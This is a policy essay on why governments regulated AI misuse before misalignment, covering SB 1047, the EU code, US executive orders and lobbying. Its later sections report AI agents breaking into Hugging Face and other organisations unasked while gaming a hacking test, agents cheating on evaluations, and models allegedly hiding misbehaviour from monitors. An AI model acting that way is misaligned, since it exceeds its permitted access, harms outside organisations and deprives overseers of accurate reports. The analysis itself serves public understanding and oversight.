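A better defence of the early attention to weapons is that it required less new evidence. To support a rule, an official has to believe that a model can do something dangerous, that somebody or something will make it happen, and that serious harm will follow. Past attacks have largely settled the last two points for chemical weapons. In 1995, the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people by releasing nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. Officials therefore only need to know what a model would add. For misalignment, all three points were in dispute in 2023.

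A low probability may also be enough if the harm is large. Suppose an official thinks there is a one in ten thousand chance of AI causing an engineered epidemic that would kill a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, which could easily justify a modest testing programme. Small trials with null results can't rule out a probability that low.

But the same calculation applies to loss of control, where the possible harm is at least as great. An official who accepts a tiny probability as grounds for acting on epidemics but not on loss of control must be relying on something besides expected harm, presumably familiarity. This is defensible, because an estimate based on past attacks is more reliable than one based on theory, and a government that acted on every small chance of a vast disaster would always have another to act on. Still, the official is applying different evidence standards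 to the two risks.

The evidence-standards explanation overlaps with the inheritance explanation, because officials know about weapons attacks largely through agencies that have investigated them for decades. The 2025 law against sexual deepfakes helps distinguish the two, because visible harm was enough to prompt it even though no agency was already responsible for the problem.

### Agencies that produce their own evidence

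Governments pay for evidence as well as use it, usually through agencies that already specialize in a subject. The evidence explanation leaves this out because it assumes that officials look at the available evidence and then choose. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute set up a group called TRAINS to test models for national security risks. Its members came from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Such a group can draw on weapons scientists, hackers and biologists. Apart from the new institute itself, none of its members had an obvious reason to study whether models deceive their developers.

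Some of this evidence is secret, which increases the imbalance. An official with a security clearance can read about a model's knowledge of warhead design, while outside scientists can't check the finding or even learn that it exists. Nobody outside the AI companies keeps a comparable secret file on misalignment. Officials could demand the same amount of proof for every risk and still favour misuse rules, because more proof about misuse reaches them.

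Britain's AISI gives some idea of what a government body does when its remit includes misalignment. It tests models for hacking and for chemical and biological dangers, but it has also studied whether they would sabotage safety research or hide their abilities. By February 2026 it was helping to fund 60 outside alignment projects, which had received £27 million in total. Its scientists had no better instruments than their American counterparts, but they had been asked a broader question.

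CAISI has also measured cheating, but it did so to keep its test scores accurate, because an agent that cheats can look more capable than it is. NIST describes one form of cheating as agents using information that would not be available in the situation a test imitates. Gray Swan counts much the same conduct as a sign of possible loss of control. The centre therefore had evidence of misalignment in its own records but treated it as a quality-control problem.

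By late November 2026 the centre had changed its name again. Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still gave the same three examples of demonstrable risks and also advertised the research on cheating. The mandate has been slow to reflect what the centre's own staff found, although the page introduces its examples with "such as", which leaves the list open, and officials don't always update web pages promptly.

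This argument for inheritance can be taken too far. Gray Swan and Transluce, the laboratory behind Zhang's study, are private organisations, and they measured misalignment without waiting for a government agency to take it up. Another private group, Active Site, produced the largest public trial on biology. An agency is evidently not needed to produce evidence, but it may matter more for getting that evidence to someone whose job is to act on it. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since British ministers might have given AISI its broad remit because scientists had already persuaded them.

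### What should follow a real incident

If officials respond to demonstrations, the events of summer 2026 should have changed policy on misalignment. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to, and later that month an agent in one of AISI's own tests tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. AISI then looked for the same behaviour under safer conditions, which gave officials a repeatable test as well as real cases. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that, in tests before its release, the model attempted such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

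The response to the hacking threshold gives a rough idea of how quickly governments should have acted. Trump signed his order about two months after Mythos Preview appeared, so a similar response to misalignment could have come by the end of September 2026. Even a strict reading of the evidence would support requiring companies to report incidents and test what their agents do unasked, including agents they use only internally. A ban or a licence would not have been necessary. The lack of a suitable agency should have caused little delay, and governments that read the same incident reports should have reacted in broadly similar ways.

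The June order followed a demonstration of skill rather than a disaster, so defenders of the evidence explanation would struggle to argue that the July attacks did too little damage to meet the standard. Officials already knew by June that models hack well. The July attacks showed that agents would use that skill against a real company when nobody had told them to. Officials might still overlook this by treating the attacks as further proof of skill and tightening only the rules on hacking.

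## The explanation from industry lobbying

Officials who weigh evidence about AI, or look for an agency to handle it, often hear from the companies they might regulate. If those companies accept rules on weapons and hacking but oppose rules on misalignment, a government may regulate misuse first even when it has good evidence about misalignment and an agency suited to handling it.

### Who bears the cost of a rule

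Misuse rules leave much of the work to people outside the company that trains the model. Prosecutors pursue hackers, DNA suppliers screen orders, and the NSA builds the test for hacking ability. The developer does most of its part late in the process, when it adds filters, checks who its customers are and perhaps shows the model to the government. The June 2026 order does not stop a company from using a new model itself while officials have early access to it.

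A rule on misalignment would have to apply much earlier than a rule on misuse. A model can deceive its developer or break out of a test machine before any customer has seen it, so a regulator would need to look at training methods, internal tests and the work a company gives its unreleased models. Companies use their strongest models for AI research, so a month's ban on internal use would delay the next model as well as the sale of the current one. If nobody knew how to make a certain kind of model safe, a serious rule would have to forbid companies to build it.

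A developer that expects lawsuits also has reason to prefer laws that treat AI as a tool in the hands of bad people. If a customer uses its model to attack a hospital, the developer can blame the customer, but it has no one else to blame if the model attacks without being asked.

Not every developer takes this position. In a July 2024 letter to California legislators, Anthropic (2024) agreed that courts would rightly not blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's use of a laptop. But it argued that AI developers have a duty to look into catastrophic uses of their models, because they can train a model to refuse.

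The burden also depends on what a rule requires, not only on the risk it addresses. A duty to report agents that escape from a test environment might take a few days of staff time per incident. The Commerce Department's export letter of June 2026, which concerned misuse, kept Anthropic's newest public model off the market for more than two weeks. Companies also have a commercial reason to fix the milder forms of misalignment, since customers don't want an agent that deletes their files. The burden argument is therefore strongest for rules that would let officials halt training or restrict internal use, and much weaker for duties to test and report.

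### How companies reach officials

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied industry influence on US AI policy through 17 interviews in January and February 2024. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewers showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

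| Channel | What it can involve | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Workshops that suggest to officials which AI risks matter | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academia | Money and computing power for university researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding details of models and training data | 9 |
| Status | Deference to engineers and famous executives | 7 |
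| Media | Influence on news coverage that officials follow | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delays to the work of standards bodies | 1 |

Agenda-setting is the channel most likely to change which risks a government regulates. One British policy expert described companies holding workshops to shape which harms policymakers see as salient. A researcher in AI ethics said that companies treat police and military uses of their models as somebody else's responsibility, and in effect tell officials to "regulate it away from us". Another interviewee mentioned efforts to move legal duties from the companies that develop models to the businesses that deploy them. These accounts fit the burden argument, although the interviewees were not comparing misuse with misalignment.

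Most interviewees who worried about industry influence feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Most also thought companies had not captured US policy, in the sense of bending it to private ends at the public's expense. Some saw mixed motives behind company support for regulation. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to catch up.

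The arguments companies use are mostly general as well. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identified 249 instances of capture and found that the most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape and harms the national interest. A lobbyist can use any of these against a rule on pathogens as easily as against a rule on deceptive models.

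### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 is a useful test because it covered both kinds of danger. The text that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and serious crimes that a model commits with limited human oversight. It required developers to be able to shut a model down completely before starting any training that would cost more than $100 million. If the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the bill barred the developer from using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, which would have ruled out most internal use. According to the burden argument, developers should oppose a law like this more strongly than almost any other.

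Most of the large developers did oppose the bill. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a critical survey of company positions, lists OpenAI, Google and Meta among the opponents, along with trade groups that represent the large developers. But Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the bill.

Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. The company said it took seriously both large-scale misuse and AI systems that "act autonomously in destructive ways". Most of its requests concerned enforcement. It wanted to drop the proposed Frontier Model Division, a state agency, and to stop the state from suing over an inadequate safety plan before any harm had occurred. It also wanted 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident. Only two requests would have narrowed the list of harms, one by excluding US military and intelligence work and the other by removing what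 the company called a vague catch-all.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, gave developers much of what they wanted in August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* (Calvin), a summary by a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes. The amended bill let the state seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. It also required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Anthropic (2024) then wrote that the bill could meaningfully improve the prevention of serious risks, though the company still objected to parts of the enforcement.

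Two of the changes in Wiener's amendments probably weakened the bill's treatment of misalignment more than its treatment of misuse, although the final text still covered autonomous crimes and had a catch-all for other grave harms. One of them required developers to record their specific tests before deploying a model, rather than before training it. That is early enough to keep a dangerous model from customers, but it may be too late for a model that misbehaves during training.

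The other change removed the Frontier Model Division. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the division would have reviewed developers' yearly certifications, advised the attorney general on violations and issued safety standards. It could have become a government body that worked on misalignment. Wiener moved its main duties to the existing Government Operations Agency. A separate supervisory board grew from five members to nine and gained expertise in CBRN weapons, infrastructure cybersecurity and AI safety.

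The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047, saying its requirements were premature and duplicated federal efforts. Newsom made similar points in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and objected that the bill singled out large models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He praised the federal AI Safety Institute for guarding against "demonstrable risks", a phrase the Commerce Department used in the institute's new mandate eight months later. He did not argue that any of the dangers the bill addressed was unreal or outside the state's responsibility.

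Lobbying may well have killed SB 1047, but a year later California adopted SB 53, whose much lighter duties on developers still covered loss of control. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's summary, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk included a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Anthropic supported the bill and OpenAI opposed it.

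### The European code

In the European Union, the list of risks changed while companies were lobbying, but loss of control was not the risk that was downgraded. The European Commission appointed thirteen experts in 2024 to draft the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and about 1,000 people could comment on their drafts. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) describes an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence. The groups found that model developers had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups, while civil society organisations and small businesses could do little in their workshops except vote for questions with emojis.

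A Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone had the same opportunity to take part. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) records similar complaints about American companies' access, but also praise for how inclusive the process was. According to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025.

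The third draft of the EU's AI code, in March 2025, made it voluntary for developers to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025), who had helped negotiate the AI Act, protested in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* that they had never intended this. They said an unchecked developer might contribute to election manipulation or discrimination, for example. Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers saw a risk that the EU would weaken its rules under pressure from US companies and the Trump administration.

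The final code names four systemic risks, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin: CBRN weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and the manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions. Manipulation covers part of what the lawmakers wanted, but fundamental rights did not return as a named risk. If developers had used their access mainly to keep regulators away from training and internal use, one would expect them to have tried hardest to remove loss of control from the list.

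Perhaps the companies thought a loss-of-control duty would burden them little. Anyone can check a chatbot for discrimination today and file a complaint, while in 2025 few people expected to catch a model escaping from its developer. This would explain the European result, but it reverses the burden argument, because the misalignment rule would then be the one they minded least. Their later behaviour also suggests this. According to *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code and Meta refused. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that deals with loss of control.

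### State laws and campaign money

The push to override state AI laws shows how a general campaign against regulation can unintentionally favour misuse rules. According to *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, OpenAI, Meta and Google backed a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. Anthropic opposed overriding state laws. A moratorium doesn't distinguish between misuse and misalignment, but if Congress cancelled the state laws without replacing them, California's duty to report loss of control would disappear while the NSA's threshold for hacking remained.

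In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and nineteen other organisations urged Senate leaders not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. They cited that summer's incidents involving AI agents and asked for binding government standards with compulsory independent audits.

Three new industry-funded super PACs appeared in August and September 2025, the year before the 2026 midterm elections. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest of the three, Leading the Future, reportedly had more than $100 million and involved two OpenAI executives, Greg Brockman and Chris Lehane. Meta reportedly put tens of millions of dollars into each of the other two.

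Candidates who expect such spending may avoid the subject of AI regulation altogether, but nothing in the groups' announced purpose suggests that they would punish candidates more for a misalignment bill than for a misuse bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made a similar threat in 2023, promising to oppose candidates hostile to advanced technology. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took the promise as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

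### The order Trump refused to sign in May

Lobbying is most directly visible in the case of Executive Order 14409, because a draft leaked before the president changed his mind. Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May 2026, and some company executives were already flying to Washington when the White House called off the ceremony. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) confirms that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks had spoken with Trump since the previous evening. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had left his White House post in March.

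The companies were divided. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured the order's voluntary testing. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would work like a licence, and that a later president could make it compulsory. Trump needed little persuading; one source told Axios that he "just hates regulation".

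He signed a revised order on 2 June. A source told Axios, in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), that Sacks had secured a 30-day testing window, kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it compulsory, and limited it to advanced models. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, had also pushed for the sentence ruling out mandatory licensing.

The leaked May draft weakens some of this evidence. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the draft was already voluntary, contained the sentence on licensing, and gave the NSA the same leading role in measuring models' hacking ability. The clearest difference is that the draft allowed officials up to 90 days with a model. The final objections cut that period by two thirds but did not change which risk the order addressed. Companies might have influenced that choice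 earlier, since officials had briefed them on the order. But the draft already dealt with hacking and not with misalignment before Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg made their calls.

Lobbying explains why the order is weak much better than it explains the order's subject. In a poll of Republican voters that Kahn cites, 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the poll, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Still, the president's voters were apparently not the reason he left this power out of the order.

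In mid-May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a broader scheme, a licensing system like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines. Drug reviewers look for harm that nobody intends, so a similar AI regulator might well have examined misalignment. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him, saying the president was not in the business of "picking winners and losers". She objected to licensing itself, and her objection would have applied equally to a licence concerned only with weapons.

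### Companies that ask for rules

Developers have accepted considerable responsibility for misalignment when they could set the terms. OpenAI and Anthropic promised to monitor for autonomous behaviour, and sixteen companies committed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. OpenAI also endorsed a bill to give congressional backing to the federal AI Safety Institute, which later began testing system autonomy. In September 2026, several company leaders called for slowing down AI development, which would cost their companies more than almost any testing rule.

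None of this proves that they would accept a binding rule. A company can rewrite its own safety policy, and when Anthropic asked California to make such policies compulsory, it added that "the state should not prescribe or enforce what is in it". The institute OpenAI supported could not compel a developer to do anything. A company also risks little by calling for everyone to slow down while its rivals show no sign of stopping. The call may still be sincere, because a company that slows down alone loses ground, and a rule that also binds its competitors protects it from that. But leaders who want that protection need a law or an enforceable agreement, and the White House accord later that month was neither.

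Wei and colleagues write that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied against the EU AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models, and *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* notes that they seem to have avoided opposing those provisions publicly.

Secrecy makes this explanation hard to disprove, though. If open opposition counts as evidence of lobbying and open support counts as a disguise for it, no company statement can weaken the case. Private documents would be better evidence, and a lobbying paper in which a company asked officials to drop loss of control and keep biological weapons would be strong support. The letters on SB 1047 are the closest available documents, and in them developers mostly asked for less enforcement or for regulation by a different level of government.

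### Steering problems towards convenient agencies

That last request suggests a way to combine the lobbying and inheritance explanations. OpenAI (2024) told Senator Wiener that federal agencies with technical expertise could best manage CBRN risks, and it named the Commerce Department, the National Security Council and the defence and intelligence agencies. It thought states could deal with matters such as deepfakes and biased hiring. In effect, the company proposed leaving weapons risks to agencies that already handled weapons. It did not say who should deal with a model that commits crimes with little human oversight, although the bill also covered that risk.

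Such a strategy would make sense because security agencies have reason to stay on good terms with developers. They need access to the newest models and cleared staff who understand them. These agencies also tend to look for foreign culprits, which would suit an American company. A new regulator with no other work, by contrast, would have time to examine the company's training methods.

There is, however, little evidence that companies choose their regulators. In early 2024, none of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought the industry was trying to capture policy through the design of governance structures. Two years later, during the drafting of the June order, the contest over who should test models was mainly between the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies. A source in the technology industry complained to Axios that the Treasury's role made no obvious sense. The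 Trump administration also circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation of frontier AI companies, probably the most convenient regulator they could hope for. That plan stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

A simpler explanation, which combines lobbying with inheritance, fits the record better. In this explanation, lobbying mostly determines how much regulation there is, and inheritance determines what kind remains. Companies resist new agencies and new binding powers of every kind, and they often succeed. Officials then have to work within existing mandates, which mostly cover weapons and hacking. This can happen even if nobody in the industry prefers misuse rules. SB 1047 is a small example. Developers objected to the Frontier Model Division because of its wide discretion, and as a result California lost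 a body that might have specialised in misalignment.

### Predictions about company behaviour

If lobbying decides which risks a government covers, provisions on misalignment should shrink or disappear between a rule's first and final drafts, while provisions on weapons and hacking survive. The two easiest drafting histories to follow, in California and Brussels, mostly do not show this pattern. Loss of control remained a covered risk in both, though Wiener's amendments on testing and the new agency partly support the lobbying explanation.

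The explanation also predicts that governments will regulate misalignment soonest where frontier developers have the least political influence. The EU fits this prediction reasonably well, since most of the leading companies are American. California fits badly, because it has more of these companies than anywhere else and still adopted a law on loss of control. A defender could answer that California's law is weak, but it goes further on loss of control than anything the federal government has produced.

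The lobbying explanation predicts that after an incident in which AI agents do harm unasked, companies will offer to investigate themselves, share what they learn and pay for outside reviewers of their choice. They will accept tougher penalties for hackers and more money for network defence, but oppose any power to inspect training or restrict internal use. The inheritance explanation predicts much the same division of labour between companies and government, so the outcome alone can't show which explanation is right, though the order of events might. If officials propose a public investigator with power over training and then drop the idea after companies object, lobbying made the difference. If nobody in government proposes one, companies may have had nothing to block.

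## How authorities responded when AI agents broke into real systems in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. Officials now had a public case in which misalignment had harmed a real company. The three explanations predict different responses. If inherited agencies and laws shape regulation, officials would treat the attack as hacking and leave OpenAI to work out why its agents did it. If officials follow the evidence, companies would face some duty by about the end of September to test for such behaviour and report it. If industry decides which risks governments cover, companies would offer to police themselves and the government would accept.

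### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI missed early warnings. In late May, according to OpenAI's account, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a server failure in early July did not grasp its significance, and testing soon resumed. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July.

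The agents were trying to get a good score on a test of hacking skill. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but they wrongly expected the scoring system to check how they had done it. They went on attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores. Some agents refused to take part. Others noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and went ahead anyway.

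OpenAI had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company later found that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

Anthropic then searched its own test records and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. *AI Gone Rogue*, a briefing from the law firm Ballard Spahr, reports that two of the three had not noticed (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four such cases and Meta had disclosed a testing incident, according to Mascellino. Britain's AI Security Institute had also published its count of nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents in its tests.

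Anthropic's cases are weaker evidence of misalignment than OpenAI's. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left some test machines online, so a model could mistake a real company's server for part of the exercise. Some of OpenAI's agents, by contrast, recorded that they were attacking a third party.

### Who investigated the cause

OpenAI ran its own investigation of the attack and invited three outsiders to examine its agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July, as Wijk and colleagues explain. The three found that the agents had developed a general way of cheating on the test within four hours and then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it.

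Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong thought the investigation's terms were far too narrow. One reader complained that OpenAI had limited the inquiry to seven questions, which left out whether the conduct was part of a broader pattern. The investigators could not query the model most responsible, which OpenAI had deactivated and locked away. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although agents running on that model had played a small part in the attack. OpenAI did, however, let the investigators return twice for more data after the planned two-day visit.

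One reader wanted an investigator as independent as the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after an air crash without the airline's consent. METR itself had called for something more systematic soon after OpenAI's disclosure. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log all such incidents and have the worst ones examined in depth, ideally by independent researchers, to find out what had motivated the agents and how training had produced those motives.

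No federal agency had this job, and no federal law required OpenAI to report the attack. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) adds that the attack probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California, Illinois and New York. Even above those thresholds, the state laws require little more than a summary. The EU requires serious incidents to be reported, but in the United States the public learned what the companies chose to disclose. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered might never have learned of the intrusions if Anthropic had not looked for them.

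Covino and colleagues proposed extending the voluntary procedure in the June executive order to models that a company uses only internally. O'Brien had pointed out in June that the procedure did not cover these models, before the attack showed why that mattered.

### Why computer-crime law fits badly

The main offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Cohen and colleagues summarise, all depend on what a person meant to do.

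| Offence | What the accused must have done | Difficulty in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | No employee chose to enter Hugging Face |
| Fraud | Accessed a computer with intent to defraud | No employee set out to cheat Hugging Face |
| Intentional damage | Knowingly sent code, meaning to cause damage | OpenAI did not know the attack was happening |
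| Reckless damage | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, then recklessly caused damage | Recklessness covers the damage but not the access |

The offence of reckless damage seems to avoid the problem. People act recklessly when they knowingly ignore a serious risk, even if they don't want the harm. Cohen and colleagues argue that a prosecutor could call it reckless to give hacking tasks to a highly capable model with its safeguards off and even a restricted link to the outside world. The missed warnings would support that case, as would the view of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

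However, the offence applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization". OpenAI wanted its agents to attack practice targets on isolated machines. If nobody at OpenAI intended them to enter Hugging Face's servers, proving that the damage was reckless would not be enough to convict.

Cohen and colleagues cite two cases in which software did more than its sender wanted. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld Morris's conviction over a self-copying program that had spread through university, government and military computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court allowed a claim over a remote software update that had caused unintended damage in a customer's car. But Morris and Porsche both meant to access other people's systems and misjudged the effects. OpenAI's agents chose the target themselves, so neither case really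 covers that situation.

A prosecutor could also argue deliberate ignorance, which courts sometimes treat as knowledge, if managers had avoided finding out what the agents were doing. OpenAI says instead that a warning did not reach the right people, and US courts disagree about whether a company knows something when its employees each know only part of it. Companies can also be guilty of crimes that employees commit at work, but an AI agent is not a legal person, so it has no criminal intent for a court to attribute to the company.

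Victims can sue under the same act, but they must still prove a violation, including that the access was intentional. The act also rules out civil claims for negligent design of software. OpenAI would presumably argue that a badly trained model is a clear example of negligent design.

A conviction would not necessarily address the cause either. A court could fine OpenAI, and prosecutors might accept an outside monitor as part of a settlement, but the act contains no standard for training a model to stay within its task. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to weaken a safeguard and who approved it, since a documented risk analysis can be a defence against a charge of recklessness. Keeping these records might make companies think harder about containment or mostly produce paperwork.

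The June order told prosecutors to prioritise AI-aided computer crime, but a president cannot change the elements of an offence. OpenAI's August account mentions no law-enforcement agency, and federal prosecutors do not appear to have charged the company by early December. The inheritance explanation predicted that a case like this would go to prosecutors. The most obvious inherited federal law covered the harm but could hardly be used against the company responsible.

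### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used more flexible laws. He announced an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes the two legal grounds. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law protects rights that a community shares. Neither was written with AI in mind, and the state's definition of a nuisance dates from 1872.

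The complaint covers much more than hacking. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta accuses OpenAI of developing models that disobey instructions, cheat and try to hide their misbehaviour from monitoring. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes a passage that calls the events "loss-of-control incidents". A public official had therefore described misalignment as the problem within four months of the disclosure. California had put loss of control into a statute the year before, which may have made this language easier to adopt.

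The old laws still influenced the complaint. Consumer law covers what a company tells the public, so Bonta emphasizes the gap between what OpenAI acknowledged and what it disclosed. According to the complaint, the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. A company that was honest about equally badly behaved agents would face a weaker deception claim, though it might still have acted unfairly.

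The fines could be small. Each of the two OpenAI entities Bonta sued faces a maximum of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the combined maximum would be $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted each person a company misled as a separate violation, which would produce a far larger sum.

The court orders Bonta wants are more important. He has asked a judge to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance, which might mean changing how it tests or even trains its models. California courts have stretched nuisance law before, as in 2017, when an appeals court upheld a ruling that former makers of lead paint had to pay for dealing with it in older homes. But lead paint was already in those homes, whereas the July attack mainly harmed one company. Bonta has to show that OpenAI's conduct endangers the public as a whole, and OpenAI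 can reply that most of this danger has not materialised.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit singled out one company over a problem that every major developer has found. He said OpenAI took misalignment seriously and had worked constructively with Bonta's office, but the complaint alleges that the company answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. Even an official with subpoena power had apparently struggled to learn what had happened.

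The suit counts against a crude version of the inheritance explanation, in which officials recognize only the kinds of harm their agencies already handle. It fits a subtler version, because a state attorney general has a broad mandate over business conduct and so had little reason to treat the problem only as hacking. But the subtler version is harder to refute, because a case under computer-crime law would have fitted it too.

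### The contest over who should test models

In Washington, agencies were competing for the job of testing models before release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, announced on 5 May that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give it early access to their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. The centre removed the announcement a few days later because the White House thought it would conflict with the planned executive order. Gold adds in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, an August 2026 report for CNN, that the White House told the centre to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies.

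CAISI had about 30 staff and a budget of less than $15 million a year. Britain's AI Security Institute had roughly three times as many staff and a much larger budget. CAISI also lacked a permanent director, which led Representative Ro Khanna to write to the commerce secretary in August.

Investigating agent behaviour is expensive for an agency of CAISI's size. According to one reader of the METR report, it estimated that the inquiry used about $400,000 of computing on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI paid for. At that price, examining 80 incidents would cost $32 million in computing, more than twice CAISI's annual funding. Most of the 80 were presumably smaller, but each would also need investigators.

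Some officials wanted the NSA to take over the testing. Others replied that only CAISI had suitable staff, and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the Treasury and the Pentagon also had roles. Some people suggested moving CAISI to another department or into the White House. A White House official told Gold that the president's team was working closely together.

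Much of the industry preferred CAISI because it had technical expertise and existing agreements with companies. This weakens the idea that developers steer AI problems towards the security agencies. But CAISI was also a comfortable choice because it cannot order companies to do anything.

Whichever agency won might not have dealt with the cause of the July attack. OpenAI never intended to release the model chiefly responsible, so a test before release might not have included it. On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, officials reviewed a draft of the secret testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and smaller companies, according to Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). In September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework.

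On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) lists three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. None of them comes from CAISI. Trump gave the group the broad task of coordinating federal work to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests.

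The choice of an intelligence chief fits the inheritance explanation, but perhaps only superficially. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and the personnel office inherited nothing that obviously suits it to AI. Trump may simply have chosen people he trusted.

### What the White House Accord covers

Five days earlier, on 29 September, the White House had hosted the company leaders who signed its Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

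webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out most of the text, which describes four layers of checks. Companies must monitor their models during training and deployment, and an internal team must make sure the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator must assess it independently. A committee of independent board members must oversee everyone involved and see that the company fixes any problems.

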